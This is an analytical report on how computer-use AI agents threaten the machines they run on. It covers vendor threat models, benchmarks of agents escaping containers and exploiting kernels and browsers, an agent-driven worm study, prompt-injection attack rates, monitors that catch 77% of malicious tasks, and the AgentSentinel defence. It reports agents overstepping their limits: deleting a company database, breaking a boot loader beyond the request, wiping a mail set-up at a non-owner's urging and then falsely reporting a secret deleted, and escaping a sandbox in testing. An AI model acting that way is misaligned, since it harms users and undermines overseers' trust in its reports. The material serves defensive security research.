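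*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, an essay from December 2025, argues for giving each agent its own limited user account. It treats the usual arrangement, in which an agent has the user's full privileges, as a design error, because people seldom share those privileges even with humans they trust. A user who wants an email drafted but not sent should withhold the ability to send it rather than rely on the agent to comply. On Windows, a separate account would also change how one classifies a failure, because an agent that got into the user's private files without authorisation would then cross the user boundary, whereas the same act from the user's own account crosses no boundary.

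### Boundaries within one account

An act within the account's rights usually breaks no boundary on Windows, where Microsoft decides which separations count as boundaries. This is less true on macOS, which also separates applications that belong to the same user. For example, a user may allow one application to use the microphone but not another.

A macOS security researcher encountered this difference with ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. wts.dev's *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched* reports that a malicious program already on the Mac could get Atlas to run a substitute for one of its components. macOS would then give the substitute the permissions the user had granted Atlas. OpenAI decided not to fix the flaw.

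The researcher traces that decision to Chrome, since Atlas uses the same underlying browser code. Chrome's threat model, its statement of which attacks it tries to stop, leaves out attacks by programs already on the machine, because such a program could tamper with other applications anyway. The researcher answers that macOS now prevents most such tampering, so a local program can still gain something by attacking the browser. By contrast, when the same researcher reported a local attack to the makers of Ghostty, a terminal application, they added a prompt. An agent that can run commands is also a program already on the machine, so a vendor that excludes local attacks excludes much of what such an agent could do to other applications.

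An agent's vendor can also draw a boundary between the model and the person it works for. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life. It has a guard meant to stop the model from changing certain settings reserved for the operator. In April 2026, OpenClaw (2026) fixed a way around the guard and rated the flaw medium, but a May advisory about the same kind of guard gave a high rating (OpenClaw, 2026). Only the owner could use the vulnerable entry point, so by Chen's method one might conclude that the owner was attacking himself. OpenClaw's developers reasoned that the model "is not a trusted principal", meaning it doesn't hold the owner's authority just because it acts on the owner's behalf.

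These advisories are the most direct response to the already-inside argument, because the vendor treated the agent as an outsider within the user's own account and fixed the flaw on that basis. But they only establish a boundary in OpenClaw, so an agent that got past the guard would have violated a guarantee made by OpenClaw, not one made by Microsoft or Apple.

### Who gains, and what

A test result can matter for security even when the agent breaks no boundary. Huang and colleagues list what a desktop account commonly holds: browser cookies, keys for logging in to other machines, access tokens, private files and connections to internal services. For most people these are worth more than the operating system, which they can reinstall. The harm can also spread beyond the computer. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reports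 a founder's account that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of his company, PocketOS. An agent with the right credentials can do that without administrator rights on the computer it runs on.

Chen's questions also have different answers when an outsider controls the agent. If text on a web page gets an agent to send away the user's files, the attacker is whoever wrote the page and the victim is the user. The attacker has gained the use of an account they could not use before.

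Researchers have seen people take over an agent's work just by talking to it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command lines on isolated virtual machines. One participant, who had no authority over an agent named Ash, claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of its emails. Ash returned 124 records and then the contents of nine messages that had nothing to do with him. The study aimed to show that such failures occur and doesn't estimate how often.

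Microsoft's severity ratings support giving weight to who benefits from an attack. A flaw that lets a remote attacker run code on someone's PC without extensive action by the user is rated Critical, the top rating, whether or not the code has administrator rights. A flaw that lets a local user become an administrator is rated lower. The comparison is only an analogy, because the ratings apply to flaws in Windows, while obeying instructions on a web page is a flaw in the agent.

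Agent vendors don't necessarily treat prompt injection as a vulnerability in their product. OpenClaw's security policy excludes it unless it leads to a bypass of a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. The policy also excludes reports of attacks that require write access to the agent's trusted local files, and it treats anyone who has authenticated to OpenClaw's central control service as a trusted operator. A practical argument for such rules is that developers can fix a broken permission check but have no comparable way to make a language model ignore every planted instruction.

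A policy of this kind determines which reports a vendor will handle as vulnerabilities, not whether someone attacked the user. When planted text makes an agent steal a password file, the theft meets both conditions in the definition of an attack, even if Windows worked as designed and the vendor closes the report. Because of the already-inside argument, though, it would still be wrong to describe the theft as a defeat of Windows.

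### Outcome levels

How far an action got is separate from what caused it and whether anyone permitted it. For most tests, four levels are enough to describe how far it got. The table assumes the agent starts from an ordinary Windows account, and the last column gives Microsoft's rating for Windows flaws that lead to each outcome.

| Level | What the agent reached | Boundary in the way | Microsoft's severity rating |
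| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | The user's own data, including saved keys and signed-in sessions | Usually none in Windows; a sandbox or a separate agent account can add one | Important for lasting changes to user data in common use; Critical if a remote attacker can run code without extensive user action |
| 2 | Another user's account, or administrator rights | User boundary | Important |
| 3 | The kernel, or the host from inside a guest | Kernel boundary or virtual machine boundary | Important for a kernel memory flaw that a local user can exploit; Critical if a guest can run code on the host |
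| 4 | The firmware | No named boundary; Microsoft does repair bypasses of Secure Boot | Important for disabling or bypassing Secure Boot without the user's consent |

The levels measure an attack's depth, regardless of how much damage it does or how much skill it takes. Deleting fifteen years of photographs is level 1, while creating an empty file in an administrator's folder is level 2. An agent with an external keyboard may be able to change firmware settings because nobody set a firmware password, and that is level 4 even though it requires no exploit.

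A level also means little unless we know the agent's starting level and which machine the level describes. An agent that starts with administrator rights and uses them is at level 2 but has gained no new rights. If an agent becomes administrator inside a disposable virtual machine, it is at level 2 on that virtual machine but has not affected the host.

### Two hard cases

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote a small agent that let Claude run shell commands and read the output, but not control the screen. According to his post, which Neowin's *Rogue AI goes admin mode* reproduces, he asked whether it could log in to a computer on his network whose address he didn't know, then walked away and forgot about it for ten minutes.

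The agent found Shlegeris's desktop computer and logged in with his stored keys. It then upgraded the software, including the Linux kernel, and edited the configuration of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. By then Shlegeris was amused enough to let it continue, according to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*. The desktop no longer booted after a restart.

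Despite the headline, the agent did not promote itself. The account it used could already act as administrator, so it started at level 2 and stayed there. Shlegeris had asked it only to connect, and the upgrade went beyond that request. It is less clear whether the upgrade also went beyond his permission. A Slashdot commenter quotes instructions that let the agent install software without asking. If the quotation is accurate, that would amount to a general permission. Shlegeris also let the later steps go ahead.

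Nothing in the account suggests that the agent meant to cause harm or tried to get past a protection. The case is best classed as an accident that the user partly allowed. Microsoft's severity guide treats comparable cases on Windows similarly, classifying problems that require an administrator as reliability issues, not security issues. The incident is also too old to be evidence of how current models behave.

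The second case, from the *Agents of Chaos* study, again involves Ash, whose owner was a researcher named Chris. Another participant, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives and offered to reset its email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved this, and did so again when Ash checked. Ash then wiped its local mail set-up and lost access to its mail, and Chris had to reinstall the set-up by hand.

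Outside a study that invited participants to break the agents, this would be a level 1 attack by Natalie, with Ash as the means. It looks like an agent attacking itself, which would not count under the already-inside argument, because Ash had unrestricted use of the command line and could change its own files. But the loss fell on Chris, and the pressure came from Natalie, who had no authority over his agent. Although she wanted only her own secret removed, a milder aim than sabotage, she pressed for the destruction of data in someone else's mailbox and approved a drastic way of doing it. If Ash had wiped the set-up unprompted while trying to tidy its mailbox, the same damage would have been an accident.

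The attack broke no operating system boundary. OpenClaw's developers could also reject a vulnerability report about it, because Shapira and colleagues had knowingly ignored the advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The attack also failed to delete the secret. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but it had wiped only the local set-up, and Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

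## How able agents are to break a security boundary

Shlegeris's agent and Ash both did their damage with permissions they already had, and nobody had asked either of them to get past a protection. To learn whether an agent could do that, researchers tell it to try, then count how often it succeeds. These success rates measure only ability, not whether an agent would try without being told to.

An agent in arrangement A must be able to operate a graphical interface over many steps without losing track of its task, and to find a weakness in the system and turn it into a working exploit. Most tests measure only one of these two skills.

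### Operating a graphical interface

The tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes, and current models complete most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a harder successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from an email account, charges from a bank's website and details from an earlier report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim.

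Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark produces two overall scores from them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. Developers often quote the partial score instead, which is the average credit per task. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software to improve themselves, writes out both formulas. With N tasks, and a score s between 0 and 1 for each:

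- Partial score = 100 × (sum of all the s values) / N
- Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that completes 90% of every task has a partial score of 90% and a full-completion score of 0%. An agent that finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 50% on both. One model's partial score therefore can't be compared with another's full-completion score. The two measures can also rank the same systems differently, as they do in the results below, which come from a leaderboard kept by the software company Steel.dev.

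| System | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran it, and how |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on the offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, on the offline subset, best of three runs |
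| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors, at its launch in June 2026 |

Sai scores higher than Muse Spark on partial credit but lower on full completion. Small differences between rows mean little because the offline subset has only 82 of the 108 tasks and most developers graded their own models. Steel.dev lists Muse Spark's 32.0% as the best full-completion score, apparently leaving out Anthropic's 41.7% because of the modified tasks. Both figures exceed the best result at launch, 20.6%. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, compared with about 75 for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

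For a security question, full completion is a better measure than partial completion, because a partly finished exploit gives the agent no new rights. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents' failures on these long tasks when the benchmark launched had little to do with basic control of the interface. Agents lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, and didn't check their work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Some of these failings would probably matter less for an agent trying to become administrator than for one filing expenses, because it has a single goal and can easily check whether it has succeeded.

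Terminal commands also made up 24.7% of the agents' actions, almost as many as clicks, at 27.4%. The Claude models had only Anthropic's computer-use tool, so they presumably typed their commands into a terminal window. Other entries on the same benchmark belong to arrangement B. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, adds a shell on the same machine. Most of the official baselines use only interface actions.

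### Hacking through the screen

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *HackWorld*, tested both skills together. Their agents worked on a Kali Linux desktop, which comes with security tools. An agent received screenshots, replied with clicks and typing, and had to break into 36 web applications with known flaws. It succeeded on an application if it submitted the secret text held there.

The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four of the 36 tasks (11.1%), or six (16.7%) when allowed 100 steps. Claude Opus 4 solved at most two. Claude Sonnet 4 and two open-source models solved none.

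Ren and colleagues attribute the low success rates to poor planning. The agents started one scanning program after another, read useful clues without acting on them, and dropped a tool after a single error. Trouble reading the screen doesn't explain the low rates, because adding a text description of the buttons and fields to the screenshot in some runs made no statistically significant difference.

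These figures are almost certainly out of date, as all the models date from 2024 or 2025. Eight of the challenges came from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that other researchers use with command-line agents. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best Cybench scores rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months. A current model might therefore do better through the screen than HackWorld's low rates suggest, but the Cybench scores can't show how much better, because those agents had a command line.

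Even if a current model solved all of HackWorld, that would also not show whether an agent can attack the computer it runs on. The flaws were in web applications, not in the desktop's operating system, Kali Linux, so stealing a secret from one of those applications gave the agent no further rights on the desktop. The agents could also start the command-line tools installed there, though they could control the desktop only through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

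### Getting out of a container

Researchers have measured the second skill, finding and using a weakness, mostly in agents that have a command line. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well agents can escape from containers. The agent gets a shell inside a container and has to read a file outside it. The container runs in a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

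Each of the 18 scenarios has a weakness that the researchers planted and did not name to the agent. Four scenarios involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the container's own settings or the program that runs it, and six involve the kernel. In most scenarios, the agent already has administrator rights inside the container. The researchers graded difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need. Levels 1 and 2 would take a specialist less than half an hour.

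In the first results, from March 2026, the large models reliably escaped at levels 1 and 2. These levels include containers that run in privileged mode, which removes most of their isolation, containers with write access to the host's folders, and containers that can reach the socket that controls the container software. All three are set-up errors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3. No model succeeded at levels 4 and 5, which involve the hardest attacks on the kernel and the container software.

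That limit held for about two months, until Marchand and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In every scenario, the model escaped in at least one of five attempts.

The comparison favors the newer model in two ways. Mythos Preview could use 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, 40 times the earlier budget, and success on this benchmark tends to rise with the budget. The share of scenarios solved at least once in five attempts is also usually higher than the success rate per attempt. A model that succeeds in 40% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Mythos Preview's rate per attempt was still high. It failed 14 times, which gives a success rate of about 84% if it made all 90 attempts (five in each of 18 scenarios).

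In all 14 failures, the agent had crashed the sandbox while running a destructive exploit. Marchand and colleagues counted a crash as a failure because it ends the attempt and would attract attention. Crashes also accounted for 47% to 65% of the failures of the three other new models. Some crashed only the container, while others, typically after a kernel exploit, crashed the whole virtual machine. If an attack failed that way on someone's own computer, the user could lose any unsaved work.

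Some of the older failures reflected unwillingness. GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of all its attempts contained wording that resembled a refusal, often tied to a request for authorisation. It succeeded in 27% of attempts overall, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Part of this drop may have occurred because GPT-5.2 was less willing to try, so a tester could not conclude from the two success rates alone that OpenAI's models had become less able to escape.

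The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers an ordinary container too weak to be a security boundary on its own and recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. The study's results support that view of containers, but the study did not test escapes from virtual machines.

### Gaining rights through the kernel

An attack on the kernel from a process with few rights is a closer comparison for an agent on a desktop. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 193 known flaws in the Linux kernel and 705 in other software. Each agent had two hours, the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had to build an exploit that read a secret that even a process with administrator rights inside its sandbox could not read. The agents used command-line programs such as Claude Code and Codex, and the developers had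 switched off the models' safeguards.

GPT-5.5 succeeded with 22 of the 193 kernel flaws (11%) and Claude Mythos Preview with 12 (6%). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with one each, and three other models succeeded with none. Across all 898 tasks, however, Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120, so a model's total on a benchmark like this is a poor guide to its skill with the kernel.

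The task was easier than it would be in practice. The agent was given the flaw, and the headline totals come from runs without standard defences, such as randomising where the kernel sits in memory. Turning these defences on reduced the success rates substantially, though not to zero. However, the scores leave out some successes that would matter on a real machine, where an attacker could use any flaw that worked. A second AI agent reviewed each success and rejected it if the exploit relied on a different flaw from the one supplied.

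GPT-5.5's successful attacks were also fairly cheap, averaging about $23 each across all kinds of software. They took an average of 50 minutes and 257 calls to the model.

### What the newest models can exploit

Anthropic's strongest model for this work is Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the company's pre-release tests, reports that the model does better than its predecessor on ExploitGym. Anthropic used a slightly different set of 869 tasks, 186 of which concern the kernel, so its totals aren't exactly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

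In one test, each model received 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147 and had to turn one into an exploit that ran its own code. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The target was the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, without the sandbox that normally surrounds it. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148.

ExploitBench, an external benchmark, leaves several defences on. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gives the model the fix for each one, which shows it where to look. Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 222 of 410 runs (54%), so those defences did not reliably stop it.

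A third test, which Anthropic calls OSS-Fuzz after the Google project that supplies its targets, requires the model to find the flaw as well as exploit it. The targets are fully patched open-source programs, and the model receives a starting point in the code but no hint about any weakness. With roughly 830 starting points, Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, or about 2%. Mythos 5 did so 13 times and Opus 5 four times. Mythos 5.1 found a memory error much more often, in 78.7% of attempts. Its predecessors were about as good at finding errors, so the improvement is in turning an error into an exploit.

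These results are better evidence of an agent's skill than of the danger it poses to the machine it runs on. Hijacking a browser engine or a media library lets an outsider run code as the user. An agent with a terminal can already do that, so the exploit would leave it at outcome level 1. To reach level 2 or 3, it would need to exploit a flaw in the kernel or in a program with higher privileges. The skills overlap because kernel exploits also involve memory errors, but GPT-5.5 succeeded less often against the kernel in ExploitGym. It solved 11% of the kernel tasks, compared with 71 of 520 tasks with ordinary programs (14%) and 27 of 185 with V8 (15%).

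Separately from these benchmarks, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability in a sandbox and read files outside its environment during testing by an external partner. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity. It shows that the model can get past a protection in a working set-up, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen.

All these figures are for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same model with classifiers that look for requests related to hacking. The classifiers fired consistently on all these tests. When they fire, most products switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for such work than Opus 4.8. An ordinary user's agent is therefore likely to do much worse than the 98% result.

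An attacker can avoid a vendor's classifiers by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied an agent using an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Their isolated network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices, and they put common, known vulnerabilities on every machine. Three of the flaws the agent exploited became public after the model's training data ended, and it got information about them from published security advisories.

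In 15 runs of seven days each, the agent gained elevated access on an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines. Guan and colleagues give this as 73.8% of the network, but it is 70%. Their figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the agent identified. The result covers the whole path from another machine to elevated access, so it doesn't separately measure the step from an ordinary account to an administrator's on the same machine.

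The study's harness supplied much of the technical knowledge that a small model lacks. Earlier evaluations had rated such models too weak for this kind of attack, and this result supersedes that conclusion, at least for machines with known flaws. A model's low score in a simple harness may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in a better one.

### How far the results carry over

None of these rates is for Windows alone, and none comes from an agent with only a screen, mouse and keyboard trying to gain rights on a fully patched computer. The table compares the tests with that second case.

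| Test | Agent's tools | Weakness | What a success gives |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| HackWorld, by Ren and colleagues | Screen, mouse and keyboard, with security tools on the desktop | Known flaws in web applications, which the agent must find | A secret from the application |
| SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues | Command line | Seeded flaw or set-up error, which the agent must find | A file on the container's host |
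| ExploitGym's kernel tasks, by Wang and colleagues | Command line | Known flaw, supplied with an input that triggers it | Control at kernel level inside a virtual machine |
| OSS-Fuzz test, by Anthropic | A harness for code, not a desktop | Flaw in a patched program, which the agent must find | Control of that program |
| Worm study, by Guan and colleagues | Command line and a specialised harness | Seeded known flaws, which the agent must find | Elevated access on other machines |

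One can estimate how far the numbers transfer by splitting the chance of success into four factors:

chance of success = W × F × E × C

W is the chance that the machine has a weakness the agent could use. F is the chance that the agent finds it, E is the chance that it then builds a working exploit, and C is the chance that it can do all this through the screen and keyboard. Each factor after W is conditional on everything before it being true.

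The tests with seeded flaws set W to 1. Installing every update removes the known flaws but leaves unknown ones and any set-up errors. No benchmark can give the value of W for a fully updated machine. W is not zero for current systems in general, since Administrator Protection had nine bypasses before Microsoft fixed them, but a given machine may have no comparable flaw within the agent's reach.

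W also limits how much an agent gains by trying again. An agent that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. Attempts on the same machine are not independent, because they all face the same software. Trying again may make up for bad luck in finding or exploiting a weakness, but it can't help if there is no weakness to exploit.

ExploitGym also sets F close to 1, because it supplies the flaw. Marchand and colleagues measured how much this helps by naming the weakness to two models in advance. Claude Opus 4.5's success on the harder tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5 improved only when its budget was small. Finding a flaw would be harder on a patched machine, because experts and automated tools have already examined the same code. Anthropic's 2% figure comes closest to that situation, but it covers ordinary programs, and finding a new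 flaw in the kernel could be easier or harder.

The only rates here for E that cover the kernel alone are the 11% and 6% from May 2026, measured without standard defences. Models have improved since then, but defences would lower the rates, so E could now be higher or lower than these figures.

An agent's ability to break a security boundary is probably high if it is allowed to type into a terminal. The Claude agents in OSWorld 2.0 appear to have worked this way, and the 257 model calls in a typical GPT-5.5 success would fit within that benchmark's limit of 500 steps. Working through the screen is still slower, though. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that low-level actions depend on accurate location and stable timing, while one shell command can replace many of them.

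Agents that work through the screen can also misread text. Ren and colleagues accepted a secret with up to five wrong characters because their agents misread the screen, but a memory address with even one wrong digit is useless. An agent can reduce this risk by writing a program to handle the exact values. Attacks through the screen should therefore be slower than attacks through a command line and succeed somewhat less often, but their success rate should not be near zero.

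If the harness prevents typing into terminals, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do, C could be much lower. None of these tests measures how often an agent could run code through another application instead.

The estimate is very different for a computer that has missed its updates. W is then close to 1, and F may be too, because public advisories describe the flaws. If the agent can use a terminal and its safeguards don't stop it, the results for known flaws apply fairly directly. The success rates on Linux are high enough that an owner should expect some attempts to succeed. The worm study suggests the same for Windows, but its averages combine Windows systems with the other machines.

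An agent in arrangement C can reach an unprotected firmware menu. Changing settings there takes only skill at operating an interface, and current models are strong at that on short tasks. But even this estimate is based on OSWorld 2.0, which contains desktop and web tasks rather than firmware menus.

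## Where harmful actions come from

The agents in the container and kernel tests had instructions to attack. An estimate for ordinary use must also include the chance that the agent tries to attack at all, which depends heavily on what triggers the attempt.

An agent chooses each action from its context, which is everything the harness has sent to the model so far. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, screenshots and command output. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending computer-use agents, describes the choice as a = T(c), where c is the context, T is the language model and a is the next action. The user's instructions and any text the agent happens to read are both in c, and the model can't reliably tell them apart.

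A harmful action can have three sources:

- Ordered harm. The user's request is itself harmful, for example to put a back door on someone's computer. A test gives the agent such requests and counts refusals and successes. The main remedies are training the model to refuse and restricting who may give it orders.
- Planted text. The user's request is harmless, but someone has put other instructions where the agent will read them. A test runs the same task with and without the planted text. The remedies are filters on what the agent reads and approval for steps that the request doesn't call for.
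- The agent's own course. Nobody asks for harm, but the agent does some while pursuing a harmless task. A test has to put a hazard or an obstacle in the way of ordinary work. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps less here, because the request gives it nothing to refuse, so narrower rights and checks on individual steps matter more.

The agent's own course covers accidents and disobedience as well as attacks.

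### Ability and inclination

An agent that does no harm may have refused or may have tried and failed. To distinguish the two, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave a model both harmful tasks and harmless ones with the same structure and difficulty. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 harmful tasks on a Linux computer, such as disabling the firewall, erasing the logs or adding a hidden administrator account. Working from a command line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 59.6% of these tasks and refused 30.8%. It refused none of the harmless tasks and succeeded in 82.7% of them.

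If the model is as able on the harmful tasks as on the twins, its success rate should be roughly the share it attempts multiplied by its ability:

(1 − 0.308) × 0.827 ≈ 0.57

The observed rate was 0.596, so refusals explain nearly all of the difference between the two sets of tasks. With the same ability and no refusals, the model would have succeeded in about 83% of the harmful tasks.

A success rate alone can hide a model's willingness to carry out harmful tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to work through the screen, it completed none of the 52 harmful tasks, but it refused only 42.3% of them. It failed the other 57.7% without refusing. Reporting only the 0% success rate would make the model look safe, even though a more skilful model with the same inclination would have done damage.

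Inactivity can also look like good judgement. *SEAM* (2026) is a benchmark of harms that become apparent only when an agent combines what it has seen on several screens. It covers 11 models in 17 configurations, and the proprietary models that avoided the harm did so largely by acting less. Such an agent would probably become more dangerous if its developer made it more active without improving its judgement.

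### When the user orders harm

CUAHarm ran each task once per model, first with a command line and then with only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The table gives the results for seven of the nine models.

| Model | Command line: succeeded | Command line: refused | Screen: succeeded | Screen: refused |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 55.8% | 21.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
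| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 30.8% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.9% | 36.5% | 17.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 1.9% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that newer models pose a greater risk of misuse. Their figures support this for Gemini and for the step from Claude 3.5 to 3.7. But GPT-5 did less harm than GPT-4o from the command line, and Claude Sonnet 4 did less than Claude 3.7. The causes of the increases also differ. Both Gemini versions hardly ever refused, so the rise from 40.4% to 88.5% when Gemini worked through the screen must come from greater capability. Claude 3.7 was more capable than Claude 3.5 and also refused much less often.

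Most models did far more harm from the command line than through the screen. When asked to disable the firewall, agents limited to the screen sometimes opened an unrelated application and got stuck there. But in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro already did almost as much harm through the screen as from the command line. Current models are much better at operating a desktop, so limiting them to the screen probably offers little protection now.

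#### What the prompt contributed

The system prompt gave the agents the computer's password and said they could use it to get administrator rights. It also told them not to give up easily. Tian and colleagues argue that this access is realistic because many people grant it to let an agent install and configure things.

The agents could act as administrators from the start, so the results are weak evidence about operating systems. Some of the tasks may not even be attacks, since a computer's owner is allowed to switch off its firewall. The benchmark is better evidence about a vendor's safeguards, which matter when the person instructing the agent has no right to do so, such as a thief with an unlocked laptop.

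Tian and colleagues also used 52 common malicious requests that need no computer, such as writing fake news or explaining how to make a drug. As chatbots, GPT-5, GPT-4o and three Claude models refused 92% to 100% of them. With the agent's system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on these requests rose from 4% to 21%. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training for conversation doesn't fully carry over to computer use. But the prompt also included an instruction to handle "requests for unrestricted information" by saving a comprehensive answer in a file. A model could read that as permission, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of having a computer.

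It is also hard to detect from outside when an agent has been told to do harm. Tian and colleagues had other language models watch the agents and flag malicious tasks, and these monitors caught 77% of them on average. A single step often reveals little about its purpose. For example, copying someone's pictures to another folder looks the same whether the aim is to back them up or steal them.

#### Intending harm and completing it

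*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 492 risky tasks, including 238 in which the risk comes from the user. The agents worked from screenshots and had at most 15 steps per task. For each attempt, a language model checked the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it intended the risky act, and a fixed rule checked whether the act took place. When the risk came from the user, agents showed intention in an average of 81.33% of attempts and completed the act in 59.07%. For tasks that involved dangerous operating system commands, the rates were 91.3% and 84.0%.

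The gap between the intention and completion scores is an imperfect measure of ability because agents complete some risky acts by accident. They often tried to close a pop-up advertisement, missed the small button and clicked the advertisement instead. One Llama model completed the risky act on pop-ups more often (72.0%) than it showed any intention to (66.3%).

Besides malicious orders, the user half includes careless ones, such as telling an agent to upload a project to a public site without checking it for passwords, and 23 tasks in which a file contains harmful instructions. Yang and colleagues renamed that last category "Note Injection" in the conference version of the paper, and this report would class it as planted text. The researchers also repeated their runs to select tasks that often triggered a risk, and they made some risks easier to trigger. The averages therefore describe hard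 cases, and ordinary work would produce far fewer harmful acts.

#### Later models

OS-Harm, a benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, has 150 tasks. *OSGuard* (2026) lists the benchmark's three parts as deliberate misuse, prompt injection and model misbehaviour, which correspond closely to the three sources. Ding, Zhai and colleagues ran OS-Harm on newer models in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) and found harmful results in 9.0% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rates for two small open-source models were 37.3% and 40.7%, even with an added safety instruction.

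These figures pool all three parts, so they don't give a compliance rate for harmful orders alone. They are consistent with two other findings. When Ding and colleagues rewrote harmless instructions as openly malicious ones, far fewer attempts ended in harm, and the models in *SEAM* refused harms that a request stated. Refusal training seems to have made real progress against openly harmful orders, at least for the Claude models. It does little to stop a determined user, who can choose a model that refuses less.

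### When planted text redirects the agent

Security researchers have demonstrated prompt injection on real products. Johann Rehberger hijacked Claude's computer use feature in 2024, the year Anthropic introduced it, and NVIDIA demonstrated attacks on coding agents in 2025. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but measuring how often they work requires repeated trials.

Hu and colleagues built BadComputerUse, a benchmark of 60 attack scenarios, and attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average across four models from that period. They consider other threats besides planted text. For example, an attacker might publish a malicious software package under a name that language models tend to invent, then wait for an agent to install it, or a tool on the agent's machine might already be malicious. The 87% is therefore best read as a success rate for deliberate attacks on agents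 in general. Because the scenarios were constructed, it doesn't measure how often a user would encounter an attack.

#### Stopping the action instead of the text

Hu and colleagues' defence, AgentSentinel, doesn't try to recognise planted text in advance. It watches what the agent's actions cause in the operating system:

1. A tracer records the programs that the agent's tools start, the files they touch and the network connections they make.
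2. When one of these operations is sensitive, the tracer suspends the program responsible.
3. An auditor, made of fixed rules and a language model that knows the current task, judges whether the operation is safe.
4. If it is, the program resumes. Otherwise AgentSentinel ends the program and adds a warning to the agent's context.

An action counts as safe only if every sensitive operation it causes is safe. This matters because one command can start several programs, and the agent's own log shows only the command and its output.

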